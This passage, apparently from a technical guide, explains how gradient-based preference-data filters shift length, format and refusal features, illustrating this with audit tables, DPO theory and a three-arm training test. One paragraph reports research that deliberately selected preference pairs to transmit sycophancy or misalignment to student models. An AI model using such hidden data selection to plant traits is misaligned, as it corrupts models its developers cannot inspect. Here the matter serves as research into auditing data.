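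Rare features are especially likely to correlate with the label by chance. Suppose only ten pairs in the kept set have an emoji in just one response. Even if emoji have no bearing on preference, there is an 11% chance that the response with the emoji is preferred in at least eight of the ten pairs or rejected in at least eight. Among 100 such features, about eleven would appear to predict the label at least 80% of the time. A random control will show that the filter's criterion isn't responsible, but a model can still learn the correlation from the kept set.

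### The Arena length audit

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) ran such an audit on 155,577 preference pairs from Arena, the website behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They wanted a reward model that judged science, mathematics and programming answers well. Three filters scored each pair by how much training on it should reduce the loss on 6,796 target pairs from those subjects, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. The filters served as baselines for a method that learns a weight for each pair instead of discarding any.

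All three filters use gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training pair $i$, meaning the direction in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and let $g_T$ be the same for the target pairs. The scores, written so that higher means more helpful, are

$$\text{TracIn: } \sum_t \eta_t\, g_i^\top g_T \qquad \text{Influence functions: } g_T^\top H^{-1} g_i \qquad \text{TRAK: } q_i^\top (Q^\top Q + \lambda I)^{-1} q_T$$

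- TracIn follows from how training works. A step on pair $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, which lowers the target loss by about $\eta\, g_i^\top g_T$. The score adds up this effect over several saved versions of the model.
- Influence functions estimate how the target loss of a fully trained model would change if pair $i$ had slightly more weight. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse reduces the effect of directions in which the loss rises steeply.
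- TRAK compresses each gradient to a short vector $q_i$, here 1,024 numbers. $Q$ contains these vectors for all training pairs, $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse, and the method averages the scores over several models or checkpoints.

The target pairs are part of the criterion, so their biases also affect which pairs the filter removes. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such a bias deliberately in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 dialogue pairs to favour longer responses, then looked for the reversed labels with a validation set whose chosen responses were all short and helpful. The influence scores detected them better than several other methods, including GPT-4o. If a developer filtered with the same scores without noticing that the validation set favoured short responses, the filter would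 remove pairs just because their chosen responses were long.

Driss and colleagues counted how often the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, in characters. The share was 40.3% in the pool and 39.9% in a random tenth. The filters gave these results:

| Filter | Chosen is shorter, 10% kept | Chosen is shorter, 90% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Test loss, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
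| TracIn | 80.6% | 41.7% | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 41.3% | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 40.1% | 1.023 | 0.619 |

When the filter kept 10% of pairs, counting words instead of characters changed these shares by at most one percentage point. One sentence in the paper's main text describes the kept pairs as skewed towards longer responses, but the explanation after it and the appendix counts both indicate a skew towards shorter ones.

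The keep-rate identity turns the shares into keep rates. With 10% of the pool kept, TracIn's rate for pairs with a shorter chosen response was

$$P(K \mid \text{shorter}) = \frac{P(\text{shorter} \mid K)\,P(K)}{P(\text{shorter})} = \frac{0.806 \times 0.10}{0.403} = 20\%$$

TracIn kept $0.194 \times 0.10/0.597 = 3.2\%$ of the pairs whose chosen response was not the shorter one, and it kept pairs with a shorter chosen response about six times as often. Influence functions kept 14% of pairs with a shorter chosen response and 7% of the rest, while TRAK kept 11% and 9%.

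Sampling error can't explain these differences. A tenth of the pool is 15,558 pairs, so the standard error of the share is $\sqrt{0.403 \times 0.597/15{,}558} = 0.0039$, or about 0.4 points. The random control differed from the pool by 0.4 points, about what sampling error would produce. TRAK's 5-point shift is more than twelve standard errors, but its standardised difference is only 0.10, compared with 0.34 for influence functions and 0.82 for TracIn.

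An audit needs to record the sign of the z-statistic. For the feature "shorter response", counting equal lengths as longer, $z$ is about −77 in the pool and +76 in the tenth of it that TracIn kept. Absolute values alone would show almost no change, although the filter had turned a preference for longer responses into a strong preference for shorter ones.

At a keep fraction of 90%, TracIn's share is 41.7%, close to the pool's 40.3%. The filter's effect is clearer in the removed tenth, whose share is $(40.3 - 0.9 \times 41.7)/0.1$, or about 28%. Even this lenient filter therefore mostly removed pairs with a longer chosen response. For influence functions, the removed tenth's share is about 31%.

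A reward model that gives every response the same score has a test loss of 0.693, and one trained on the whole pool reached 0.663. With all three filters, keeping 90% of the pairs brought the loss below 0.663, but keeping only 10% raised it above 0.693, so those models must have assigned a high probability to the wrong response in many pairs.

Driss and colleagues repeated the kept pairs, a tenth of the pool, ten times so that each run had the same number of training steps. This repetition can cause overfitting, but they also divided each run into ten segments and used the version of the model with the lowest loss on 100 separate examples. They could therefore select a version trained on each kept pair only about once, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

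The pattern of losses also suggests that length isn't the whole cause. Influence functions had a slightly higher loss than TracIn, although they shifted length less than half as much. TRAK shifted length by only 5 points and still did worse than equal scoring. Driss and colleagues call the length skew a plausible explanation for the high losses, but they don't conclude that it caused them. They also don't claim that length caused the original preferences, or that the audit measures how much the trained models rely on length. Each filter ran once at each keep fraction. The 0.4-point error covers chance in which pairs end up in a subset, but not variation between repeated runs of the scoring model.

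### Whether gradient size explains the tilt

The target pairs do not obviously explain a preference for short responses. Some came from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where preferred responses are on average 10.6% longer than the others in science and mathematics and 19.4% longer in programming. The rest were pairs of mathematical solutions that differ in correctness, and it is less clear whether the correct ones tend to be longer.

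Gradient-based selection of fine-tuning data is known to favour short text. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selected 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of three target tasks. An example's loss is averaged over its tokens, so its gradient is too. In a long answer, the token gradients partly cancel, which makes the average smaller. TracIn's product $g_i^\top g_T$ grows with the size of the example's gradient $g_i$, so short answers tend to get the most extreme scores.

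Xia and colleagues compared raw gradients with gradients scaled to equal size. The table gives the average length of the selected examples relative to a random 5% sample, and the trained model's score.

| Target task | Length, raw gradients | Length, equal-size gradients | Score, random | Score, raw gradients | Score, equal-size gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11% | 14% | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
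| TydiQA | 19% | 42% | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 18% | 96% | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 |

Scaling removed nearly all of the length effect on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks with written-out solutions. It barely changed the effect on MMLU, whose answers are single letters, so short examples probably suit that task.

This mechanism doesn't directly apply to the Arena audit. A reward model produces one score at the end of each response, so its loss isn't an average over the response's tokens. A bias towards short text would also favour pairs in which both responses are short, whichever one the user chose.

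Another effect of gradient size does depend on the label. For a pair with reward margin $m$, the gradient of the reward model's loss is

$$-\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla r(x,y_c) - \nabla r(x,y_r)\big)$$

As in DPO, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label. For a model that has learned the Arena pool's 60% preference for longer responses, those are the pairs whose chosen response is shorter. If the model uses only length, $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.597 for those pairs and 0.403 for the others, so their gradients are about 1.5 times as large.

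If scores were normally distributed around zero in both groups, with a standard deviation 1.5 times as large for pairs with a shorter chosen response, keeping the top 10% would raise those pairs' share from 40% to about 62%. That is slightly more than the 57% for influence functions, but it would account for only about half of TracIn's rise to 81%.

The direction of the gradients could account for the rest. If the scoring model gives length more weight than the target labels justify, $g_T$ points towards reducing that weight, and every pair with a shorter chosen response scores higher. But each score estimates the effect of one pair with the rest of the pool unchanged. A new model trained only on the top-scoring tenth would lack the opposing pairs and could learn to prefer shorter responses.

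The smaller shifts for influence functions and TRAK fit this account, because their inverse matrices reduce the effect of directions that many pairs share. The published figures don't show how much of the shift comes from gradient size, but repeating the audit with TracIn scores from gradients scaled to equal size would.

### Finding features nobody listed

Driss and colleagues found the length shift because they measured length. A developer can look for other shifts by training a classifier to tell kept pairs from removed ones. The classifier takes the text of each pair as input, and its AUC on held-out pairs measures how different the two sets are. All pairs that share a prompt should go in the same split, since the classifier could otherwise memorise prompts. A second classifier, trained to tell a random control from the rest of the pool, should have an AUC of about 0.5.

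The classifier can be run both with and without the preference label. If it performs much better with the label, the filter selected on how features relate to the label as well as on the content of the pairs. The held-out pairs that the classifier places most confidently in the removed set are good ones to read first.

This method doesn't identify the feature or show whether it is spurious. A filter that correctly removes nonsense also produces a high AUC. The AUC can also stay near 0.5 when a filter removes every pair on a rare topic. Suppose 40 of 10,000 pairs are about medicine doses, and a filter removes all of them and a random half of the rest. Even the best possible classifier could reach an AUC of only 0.504.

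Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that does produce names for features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input with a few active features from a fixed list. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. Train the autoencoder on these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair.
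2. Show a language model five pairs with high values of a feature and ask what distinguishes the two responses. Then have another model apply that description to 300 other pairs. Keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values after a Bonferroni correction.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the label, with the length difference as a control.

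On Arena data, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. Movva and colleagues confirmed that high values of the refusal feature corresponded to correct refusals of harmful requests. A filter that removed pairs with unusual labels could strengthen this preference against refusals, and an audit that checked only response length would not detect the change.

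For a filter audit, the autoencoder and its descriptions should come from the whole pool, because training a separate autoencoder on each subset would give lists of features that don't match. With one shared list, the developer can compare how common each feature is, and how strongly it predicts the label, in the kept set and the controls. Running the third step once without the length control also helps, because the control can hide features closely tied to length.

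Movva and colleagues' features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels. Three outside researchers rated 41 of the 47 predictive features as helpful and all 47 as interpretable. But the descriptions are less precise than they seem. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass the test with a correlation of about 0.18, so it may account for only 3% of the variation in its feature. A list of 32 features also can include few rare ones, and the embeddings don't include the prompt. Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics and programming questions because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness, so the method would be poor at detecting whether a filter favours wrong answers.

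Inverse Constitutional AI, a method from Findeis and colleagues, prompts a language model to write principles that would explain the labels. A developer could run it on the kept set and on a control and compare the principles. Movva and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own method as with Inverse Constitutional AI, and report that the latter missed the preference against refusals on Arena. Inverse Constitutional AI also identifies only features that explain labels, so the principles might not change if a filter removed most of the formal writing from both chosen and rejected responses.

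*Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduces an open-source toolkit that measures which personality traits a preference dataset encourages, and applies it to human-feedback data from Arena, PRISM and MultiPref. The toolkit could show that a filter has made confident or friendly responses win more often, but it isn't designed to detect whether the filter has removed a topic or a group of annotators, or increased factual errors.

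Reading pairs can reveal problems that none of these tools detect. An auditor can mix 100 removed pairs with 100 kept ones and hide the scores, the labels and the filter's decisions. Two people then choose the better response in each pair and note anything unusual, and the auditor compares their answers for the two groups. Hiding the decisions matters because readers tend to find fault with a pair if they know the filter rejected it.

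Reading the flagged pairs also shows whether a filter does what its designers intended. Min and colleagues had people check 100 pairs that influence functions had flagged in the original dialogue data, and 47 were mislabelled. A filter that removed every flagged pair would also have discarded the other 53, which had no confirmed error.

Sample size limits this method. A sample of 100 pairs has a 5% chance of missing a kind of pair that makes up 3% of the removed set, and a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. If a feature occurs in about half of each group, a difference of less than 14 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance. Readers may also share the annotators' tastes and see nothing odd in a set where the longer response always wins.

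### A one-page audit record

The following record is for an invented filter that keeps the quarter of a pool with the largest reward margins.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pool | 40,000 pairs; file version and checksum; supplier had already removed duplicate prompts |
| Filter | Top 25% by reward margin; name and version of the reward model; ties broken at random |
| Result | 10,000 pairs kept, 30,000 removed; all scores and removed pairs stored |
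| Controls | 200 random subsets of 10,000 pairs; 200 more matched by topic |
| Listed features | 40, chosen before the comparison |
| Keep fractions | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%; length shift grows as the filter gets stricter |
| Groups nearly lost | Requests for haiku: 60 in the pool, 1 kept |
| Kept-or-removed classifier | AUC 0.58 without the label, 0.66 with it, 0.50 for a random control |
| Blind reading | 100 kept and 100 removed pairs; readers agreed with the label in 81 and 68 |
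| Not checked | Factual accuracy; annotator groups, which the supplier doesn't release |
| Responsible | Name of the auditor, date, and who can approve the filter |

| Feature | Pool | Middle 95% of random controls | Kept | Removed | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 58.0% | 57.2–58.8% | 71.0% | 53.7% | +0.26 |
| Refusal is chosen, in pairs with one refusal | 50% | 44–56% | 30% | 55% | −0.40 |
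| Prompt asks for poetry | 3.0% | 2.7–3.3% | 0.8% | 3.7% | −0.13 |
| Chosen response comes from model A | 30.0% | 29.2–30.8% | 30.5% | 29.8% | +0.01 |

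## Judging whether a shift will change the trained model

In the invented audit record, the filter raised the share of pairs with a longer chosen response from 58% to 71%. A model trained on the kept pairs may write longer answers or misjudge good short ones, but this also depends on what else in the pairs predicts the label, on the training loss and on the model's earlier training.

### A theory of spurious learning in DPO

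*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) calculates how much weight DPO gives to a spurious feature in a simplified, log-linear model. Each response is described by a list of features, some of which measure quality while the others are spurious. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of this total. If the reference model has the same form, DPO becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected responses' features.

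The exact solution has no simple formula, so the researchers assume that reward margins are small, which makes the curve $\sigma$ nearly straight. Take one quality feature and one spurious feature, with $Q$ for the quality gap and $L$ for the length gap. The changes in their weights after training are then

$$w_L = \frac{2}{\beta D}\Big(\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Q)\,E[L]}_{\text{mean bias}} - \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(Q,L)\,E[Q]}_{\text{leakage}}\Big), \qquad w_Q = \frac{2}{\beta D}\Big(\operatorname{Var}(L)\,E[Q] - \operatorname{Cov}(Q,L)\,E[L]\Big)$$

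where $D = E[Q^2]E[L^2] - E[QL]^2$ is positive. Length can gain weight through two channels. Mean spurious bias is present when chosen responses are longer on average. Leakage is present when the length gap is correlated with the quality gap, and it can operate even if the average length gap is zero.

A negative correlation gives length a positive weight because of the minus sign. DPO pushes every pair towards a positive margin. If pairs with a small quality gap tend to have a large length gap, putting some weight on length increases the margin for pairs where quality contributes little.

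Berkson's paradox produces this kind of negative correlation. In the earlier worked example, a filter scored pairs by $Q + 0.5L$, with $Q$ and $L$ independent in the pool. If the pool's average quality gap is one standard deviation, the formulas give these weights:

| Training pairs | Mean length gap | Chosen response is longer | Weight on length, relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0 | 50% | 0 |
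| Middle half by score | 0 | 50% | 0.41 |
| Top tenth by score | 0.78 | 80% | 0.46 |

A length audit of the middle half would find no change, yet a model trained on that half learns nearly as strong a preference for length as one trained on the top tenth. Both models come close to the scorer's ratio of 0.5, though the margins in this example aren't small, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Because a length audit can miss this effect, an audit should also compare the length gap with an independent measure of the quality gap, such as human ratings. The method in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which is meant to teach a model new facts without also teaching a style, has the same limitation. The paper notes that cancelling the average difference in style doesn't remove leakage.

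The formulas also show when a length gap is harmless. Suppose better responses are longer only because they contain more, so that $L$ equals $0.5Q$ plus independent random variation with a mean of zero. Then $E[L] = 0.5\,E[Q]$ and $\operatorname{Cov}(Q,L) = 0.5\operatorname{Var}(Q)$, so the two terms cancel and $w_L$ is zero. Length predicts the label, but it adds no information if the model can measure quality directly. Early in training, however, each weight grows in proportion to the feature's average gap. DPO therefore rewards length at first and reverses this later, so a short training run could end before the reversal.

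### Why more data from the same source does not help

The weights depend only on the averages, variances and covariances of the training distribution, so adding more pairs that passed through the same filter doesn't change them. Adding pairs from another source, including those the filter removed, can change them.

Moya and colleagues divide a model's shortfall in use into two parts. The estimation error comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term comes from the difference between the training data and the conditions of use, and it stays the same however many pairs the developer collects. If the quality gap has the same average in both settings, the average log probability of the correct preference changes by about

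$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,w_L\,\big(E_{\text{use}}[L] - E_{\text{train}}[L]\big)$$

Under this approximation, a positive weight on length is harmless if better answers are longer than worse ones by the same amount in use as in the training data, but harmful if the gap is smaller or reversed.

The theory rests on three main assumptions:

- People's preferences don't change when only the spurious features change.
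- The features stay fixed during training, and only their weights change.
- Reward margins are small.

Because language models change their internal features as they train, and their margins can grow large, the researchers also ran experiments outside these conditions. In one, they scrambled quality and spurious features with a random nonlinear function and trained a small neural network on the result. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they disagreed. When the correlation was reversed, its accuracy was about 25%, and more training data didn't raise it.

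In another experiment, a language model learned to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while attributes such as lobby size and number of employees only correlated with the answer. After DPO, accuracy was 92% on similar data, 74% when the correlation was absent and 64% when it was reversed. Adding ties (pairs of nearly equal hotels with random labels) raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to 87%. The researchers built the spurious attributes into the data, so the results show that the mechanism works outside the linear model but don't measure how strong it is in ordinary preference data.

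### DPO on the long and short parts of UltraFeedback

An older experiment used real preference pairs and a much larger shift than most filters cause. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They used DPO to train Tulu2-13B on each set and on the full dataset.

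They also trained it with SamPO, their modified version of DPO. SamPO randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before computing the implicit rewards, so the longer response doesn't contribute more terms to the sum. The table shows accuracy in per cent. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the average covers five benchmarks.

| Training pairs | GSM8K, DPO | IFEval, DPO | Average, DPO | Average, SamPO |
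|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 40.56 | 37.17 | 49.69 | 49.69 |
| Chosen always longer | 41.24 | 37.89 | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen always shorter | 34.50 | 6.00 | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | 42.61 | 43.76 | 51.97 | 52.81 |

The long and short sets are the same size, so the number of pairs can't explain the 10.4-point gap between their averages under DPO. SamPO reduced that gap to 1.0 point. Most of the damage therefore came from combining short chosen responses with a loss that sums over tokens. Because the same selection shift can do much more harm under one loss than another, a developer should test a filter with the loss that the final training run will use.

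The two sets also contain different prompts, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Lu and colleagues didn't train on a random sample of 27,000 pairs, so the full dataset's advantage over the long set could come from its size, its mixture of lengths or both.

In Lu and colleagues' main comparison, the effect of the same preference data on answer length depended on the starting model. DPO on the full UltraFeedback data lengthened Tulu2-13B's answers on AlpacaEval 2 from 262 to 372 tokens, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers only went from 421 to 422. They attribute this to Llama's extensive earlier training, which already included preference learning. However, Llama's length-controlled win rate also barely changed, from 22.92% to 23.20%, so the model may have learned little from these pairs.

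### Format bias from under 1% of the data

A feature can affect a model even if it is uncommon in the training data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all pairs containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and then added a few biased pairs. The two responses in each added pair were identical except that only the chosen one was formatted with bold text or a list. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in format. A model with no preference for either format would choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

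| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The unfiltered set had 71,600 pairs, and 0.14% of that is only about 100. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The rise for lists is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the first step for bold text could be.

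The linear theory helps explain why so few pairs were enough. Suppose that in a share $p$ of the pairs, only one response has a particular format, and that in those pairs it is always the chosen response and the quality gap is zero. The format's final weight is then $2/\beta$ for any value of $p$, which affects only how quickly training reaches that weight.

This matters for filters that remove the last counterexamples to a rare pattern, such as the check that allowed mentions of other developers only in rejected responses. The standardised difference for a rare feature is small, so an auditor who ranks features by it may overlook the problem, whereas the bias ratio would reveal it. The doses in the table don't carry over directly to ordinary pairs, because the added pairs differed only in format, while ordinary pairs differ in many other ways that could also explain the label.

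Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the bias carried over to language models. They used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained on these pairs with DPO. All the trained models used more bold text and lists than the starting model, even when the reward model had seen neither format. Repeating the procedure with new responses increased the bias further. One round on 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as one run on 60,000, so repeating the selection mattered more than the number of pairs.

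Deleting every pair with either format removed 57% of the pairs and brought both format preferences close to 50%, but accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on RewardBench's harder chat comparisons and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. Training a model on a random 43% of the pairs would have tested that explanation.

### Do imbalances in the data predict a model's errors?

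*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) compared training data with the errors of four reward models trained on it. For each of five features (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), a language model rewrote 100 responses to have more of that feature while keeping the rest of the content similar. The researchers then compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people.

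The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs, averaged over models and features. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward changes that people slightly disliked.

The size of an imbalance in the training data poorly predicted the size of the error. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs and on only 12.6% of the list pairs. The models and people both strongly preferred lists, at about the same rate, so a preference for lists was mostly accurate on these questions. An audit that treated every imbalance as a fault would have wrongly started with lists.

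In Zhang and colleagues' figures for UltraFeedback, exclamation marks appear in 22.5% of chosen responses and 24.0% of rejected ones. But Zephyr-7B, which was trained on this dataset, preferred the version with exclamation marks in 72% of test pairs. The researchers call this consistent with the data, although the data slightly favors responses without exclamation marks. The model's earlier training, or features that occur alongside exclamation marks, may have mattered more than this small difference.

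Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested whether changing the data would change the errors. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward models further on these pairs, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the overall RewardBench score barely changed.

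| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The experiment is good evidence that training pairs can cause or remove reliance on a feature. It also shows that correcting an imbalance can create new errors. The reward models had scored lists about as favourably as people did and sycophancy somewhat less favourably, so training on pairs that penalised both features made the models score them too low compared with people's judgments.

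*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar overcorrection for length. Several reward models trained on data curated to remove a preference for long responses had the opposite bias and preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

### How much of a shift reaches the model

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that differences in preference data predict model behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder to measure how groups of related features differed between chosen and rejected responses in the Olmo 3 preference data. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these data with DPO and measured how the same features changed in its answers. Across the whole dataset, the differences in the data explained 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). The data also favoured complying with some unsafe requests, and the trained model's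 safety score fell.

Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of these groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, and Bhalla and colleagues say that groups this rare don't noticeably change behaviour. In *From Lists to Emojis*, 0.14% biased pairs did have a 20-point effect, but those pairs differed only in format, and the test directly measured a reward model's preference for that format. Bhalla and colleagues measured features that varied alongside many others, and looked for changes in freely written answers. The prompts also came from the training dataset, so the high $R^2$ doesn't show that the predictions hold for new kinds of prompt.

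Research on text classifiers makes the same distinction between data and model. *UNMASK* (2026) distinguishes the features that correlate with a label from the features that a trained classifier uses, and looks for the used features among the correlated ones.

A filter can also change a model through a shift that no list of features would include. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* discusses datasets that transmit signals not visible in their individual examples. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small teacher model scored 740,000 preference pairs, and the researchers selected 25,000 of them to transmit either sycophancy or misalignment in this way. Every student model showed more of the intended trait after DPO on the selected pairs than after DPO on a random subset. The researchers chose these pairs deliberately, so the result doesn't show that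 ordinary filters do this by accident, but it does mean that a clean audit of features can't replace a training test.

### A training test with three arms

A team can test a suspected length shift by training the same model on three sets of equal size:

1. The kept set.
2. A random control from the pool.
3. A length-matched kept set, which contains only pairs that the filter kept but has the same distribution of length gaps as the pool.

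Matching requires dropping some pairs. Suppose the filter keeps 10,000 pairs, and the chosen response is longer in 7,100 of them, compared with 58% of pairs in the pool. The matched set can contain all 2,900 of the other pairs and 4,005 of the longer-chosen ones, for a total of 6,905. The other two arms should also have 6,905 pairs each, one drawn at random from the kept set and the other from the pool. The team should match within narrow bands of length gap, because two sets can have the same share of longer chosen responses but very different length gaps.

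All arms need the same starting checkpoint, loss and number of steps, and at least three runs each with different random seeds. Testing on a smaller model takes less compute, but the result may not hold for the target model. On the same data, Llama's response length stayed stable while Tulu's grew.

The team then compares the arms on three kinds of measurement:

- **Win rates and answer length.** The team compares raw and length-controlled win rates, along with the average length of the answers. Another check compares only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) used pairs within three tokens of each other, but this left only 100 to 250 comparisons per setting, too few to detect a small difference.
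- **Accuracy on conflict pairs.** These are held-out pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. They should come from the pool, not the kept set, and have labels that several people or an answer key have confirmed. Subtracting this accuracy from the accuracy on pairs whose better response is longer gives what Moya and colleagues call the spurious gap.
- **Worst-group accuracy.** The team divides the held-out pairs by topic and by which response is longer, and compares the weakest groups across arms. It should choose the groups before training and give each at least a few hundred pairs, since the lowest of many small groups will be low partly by chance. Balanced data alone is no guarantee here, because, as Dharmasiri and colleagues found with images, a subset with little bias can still produce a poor classifier.

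For a reward model, a simpler measurement is the correlation between its scores and response length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 for its method, the lowest of those it compared. Zero correlation isn't necessarily the right target, because good answers may need to be longer. Using pairs of responses that differ only in the suspected feature avoids this problem. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) average the squared reward margin over such pairs, so the result is zero for a model whose rewards don't depend on the feature.

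Different patterns of results support different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Kept set beats the random control on length-controlled score and does as well on conflict pairs and weak groups | The filter helps, and the length shift has no measurable cost |
| Kept set does worse than the control on conflict pairs, and the matched set recovers | The length shift causes the harm |
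| Kept and matched sets both do worse than the control on conflict pairs | Leakage or another feature is responsible |
| Kept set beats the control on raw win rate but not on the length-controlled one | The apparent gain comes from longer answers |
| Matched set does worse than the kept set on every measure, including conflict pairs | Matching removed useful pairs, and length may reflect real quality |
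| Only one topic gets worse, in both the kept and matched sets | The filter removed examples that the topic needs |
| All three arms do worse than a model trained on the full pool | The smaller number of pairs matters more than the filter |

In theory, the third pattern arises because matching removes the filter's effect on the average length gap but can leave the quality and length gaps correlated, as in the middle half of the worked example. It also helps to check every arm's accuracy on pairs whose better response is longer. If this accuracy falls as accuracy on conflict pairs rises, the model may have learned to prefer short answers instead of judging quality better.

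A test that finds no difference between two arms may have missed a small one. With 1,000 conflict pairs and accuracy near 50%, the standard error for one model is 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of up to about 4 points between the arms could be due to chance. If a loss of 2 points would justify rejecting the filter, the team needs about four times as many pairs, and enough training runs to show that the difference is larger than the variation between seeds.

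## Correcting a filter that shifts the data

A developer who finds a harmful shift can change the filter's score, the rule that applies it, the weights of the kept pairs or the data itself. Changing the score or rule only requires ranking the pool again, while learned weights and added pairs require more training runs. After any of these changes, the developer should repeat the audit, because correcting one feature can shift others.

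### Adjusting the score

If a score depends on a feature unrelated to quality, the most direct repair is to subtract that dependence before ranking. Chen and colleagues do this with a length penalty on implicit rewards, and Zhang and colleagues do it with a length penalty in their fine-grained filter. In their step-length study, Wang and colleagues developed two repairs for average log probability, which favours long reasoning steps because the first token of each step is hard to predict.

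The simpler repair leaves the first tokens out. For a response of $T$ tokens in $n$ steps, the score becomes

$$A_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{first tokens}} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The other repair keeps the first tokens but estimates how much their share, $Z = n/T$, changes the average $A$. It fits a regression over all the responses and subtracts the term for $Z$:

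$$A = \beta_1 A_{\text{first}} + \beta_2 A_{\text{drop}} + \gamma Z + \varepsilon, \qquad A_{\text{adjusted}} = A - \gamma Z$$

Here $A_{\text{first}}$ is the average log probability of the first tokens alone. The fitted $\gamma$ was −0.68, so the adjustment adds 0.068 to the score of a response with 10-token steps and 0.011 to that of a response with 60-token steps.

Dropping first tokens raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH500 from 59.4% to 77.8%, and the regression raised it to 80.0%. Random selection gave 73.2%, so about two thirds of the larger gain only undid the damage from the original score. Training on the responses with the lowest adjusted scores still gave 77.4%, which suggests that the adjusted score predicts quality only weakly. Across four models and two datasets, the repairs beat an earlier method, which scores each step with limited context, by an average of 6.3 and 9.1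 points.

A single coefficient may not suit all the data. When Wang and colleagues fitted the regression to each source model separately, $\gamma$ ranged from −0.23 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to −1.28 for gpt-oss-120b. The pooled correction is therefore about half the size of the effect within gpt-oss-120b's responses and three times the size of the effect within DeepSeek's. *One Bias After Another* reports that the direction of length bias also varied between reward models, so a penalty fitted to one could worsen the bias of another.

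Removing length can also remove useful information. When Qi and colleagues normalised implicit rewards by length, the selected data gave a less accurate reward model. Regression can do the same. Suppose a scorer is perfect, so that its margin equals the quality gap $Q$, and better responses in the pool are longer because they contain more, so that $L = 0.5Q$ plus independent variation. If both $Q$ and that variation have a variance of 1, regressing the margin on length alone gives a slope of 0.4. Subtracting $0.4L$ lowers the score's correlation with quality from 1 to 0.89. Adding human quality ratings to the regression would avoid this error, because the coefficient on length would be zero.

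### Selecting within strata

A developer can also leave the score unchanged and divide the pool into groups, called strata, by the feature that shifted. The filter then keeps the same fraction of each stratum.

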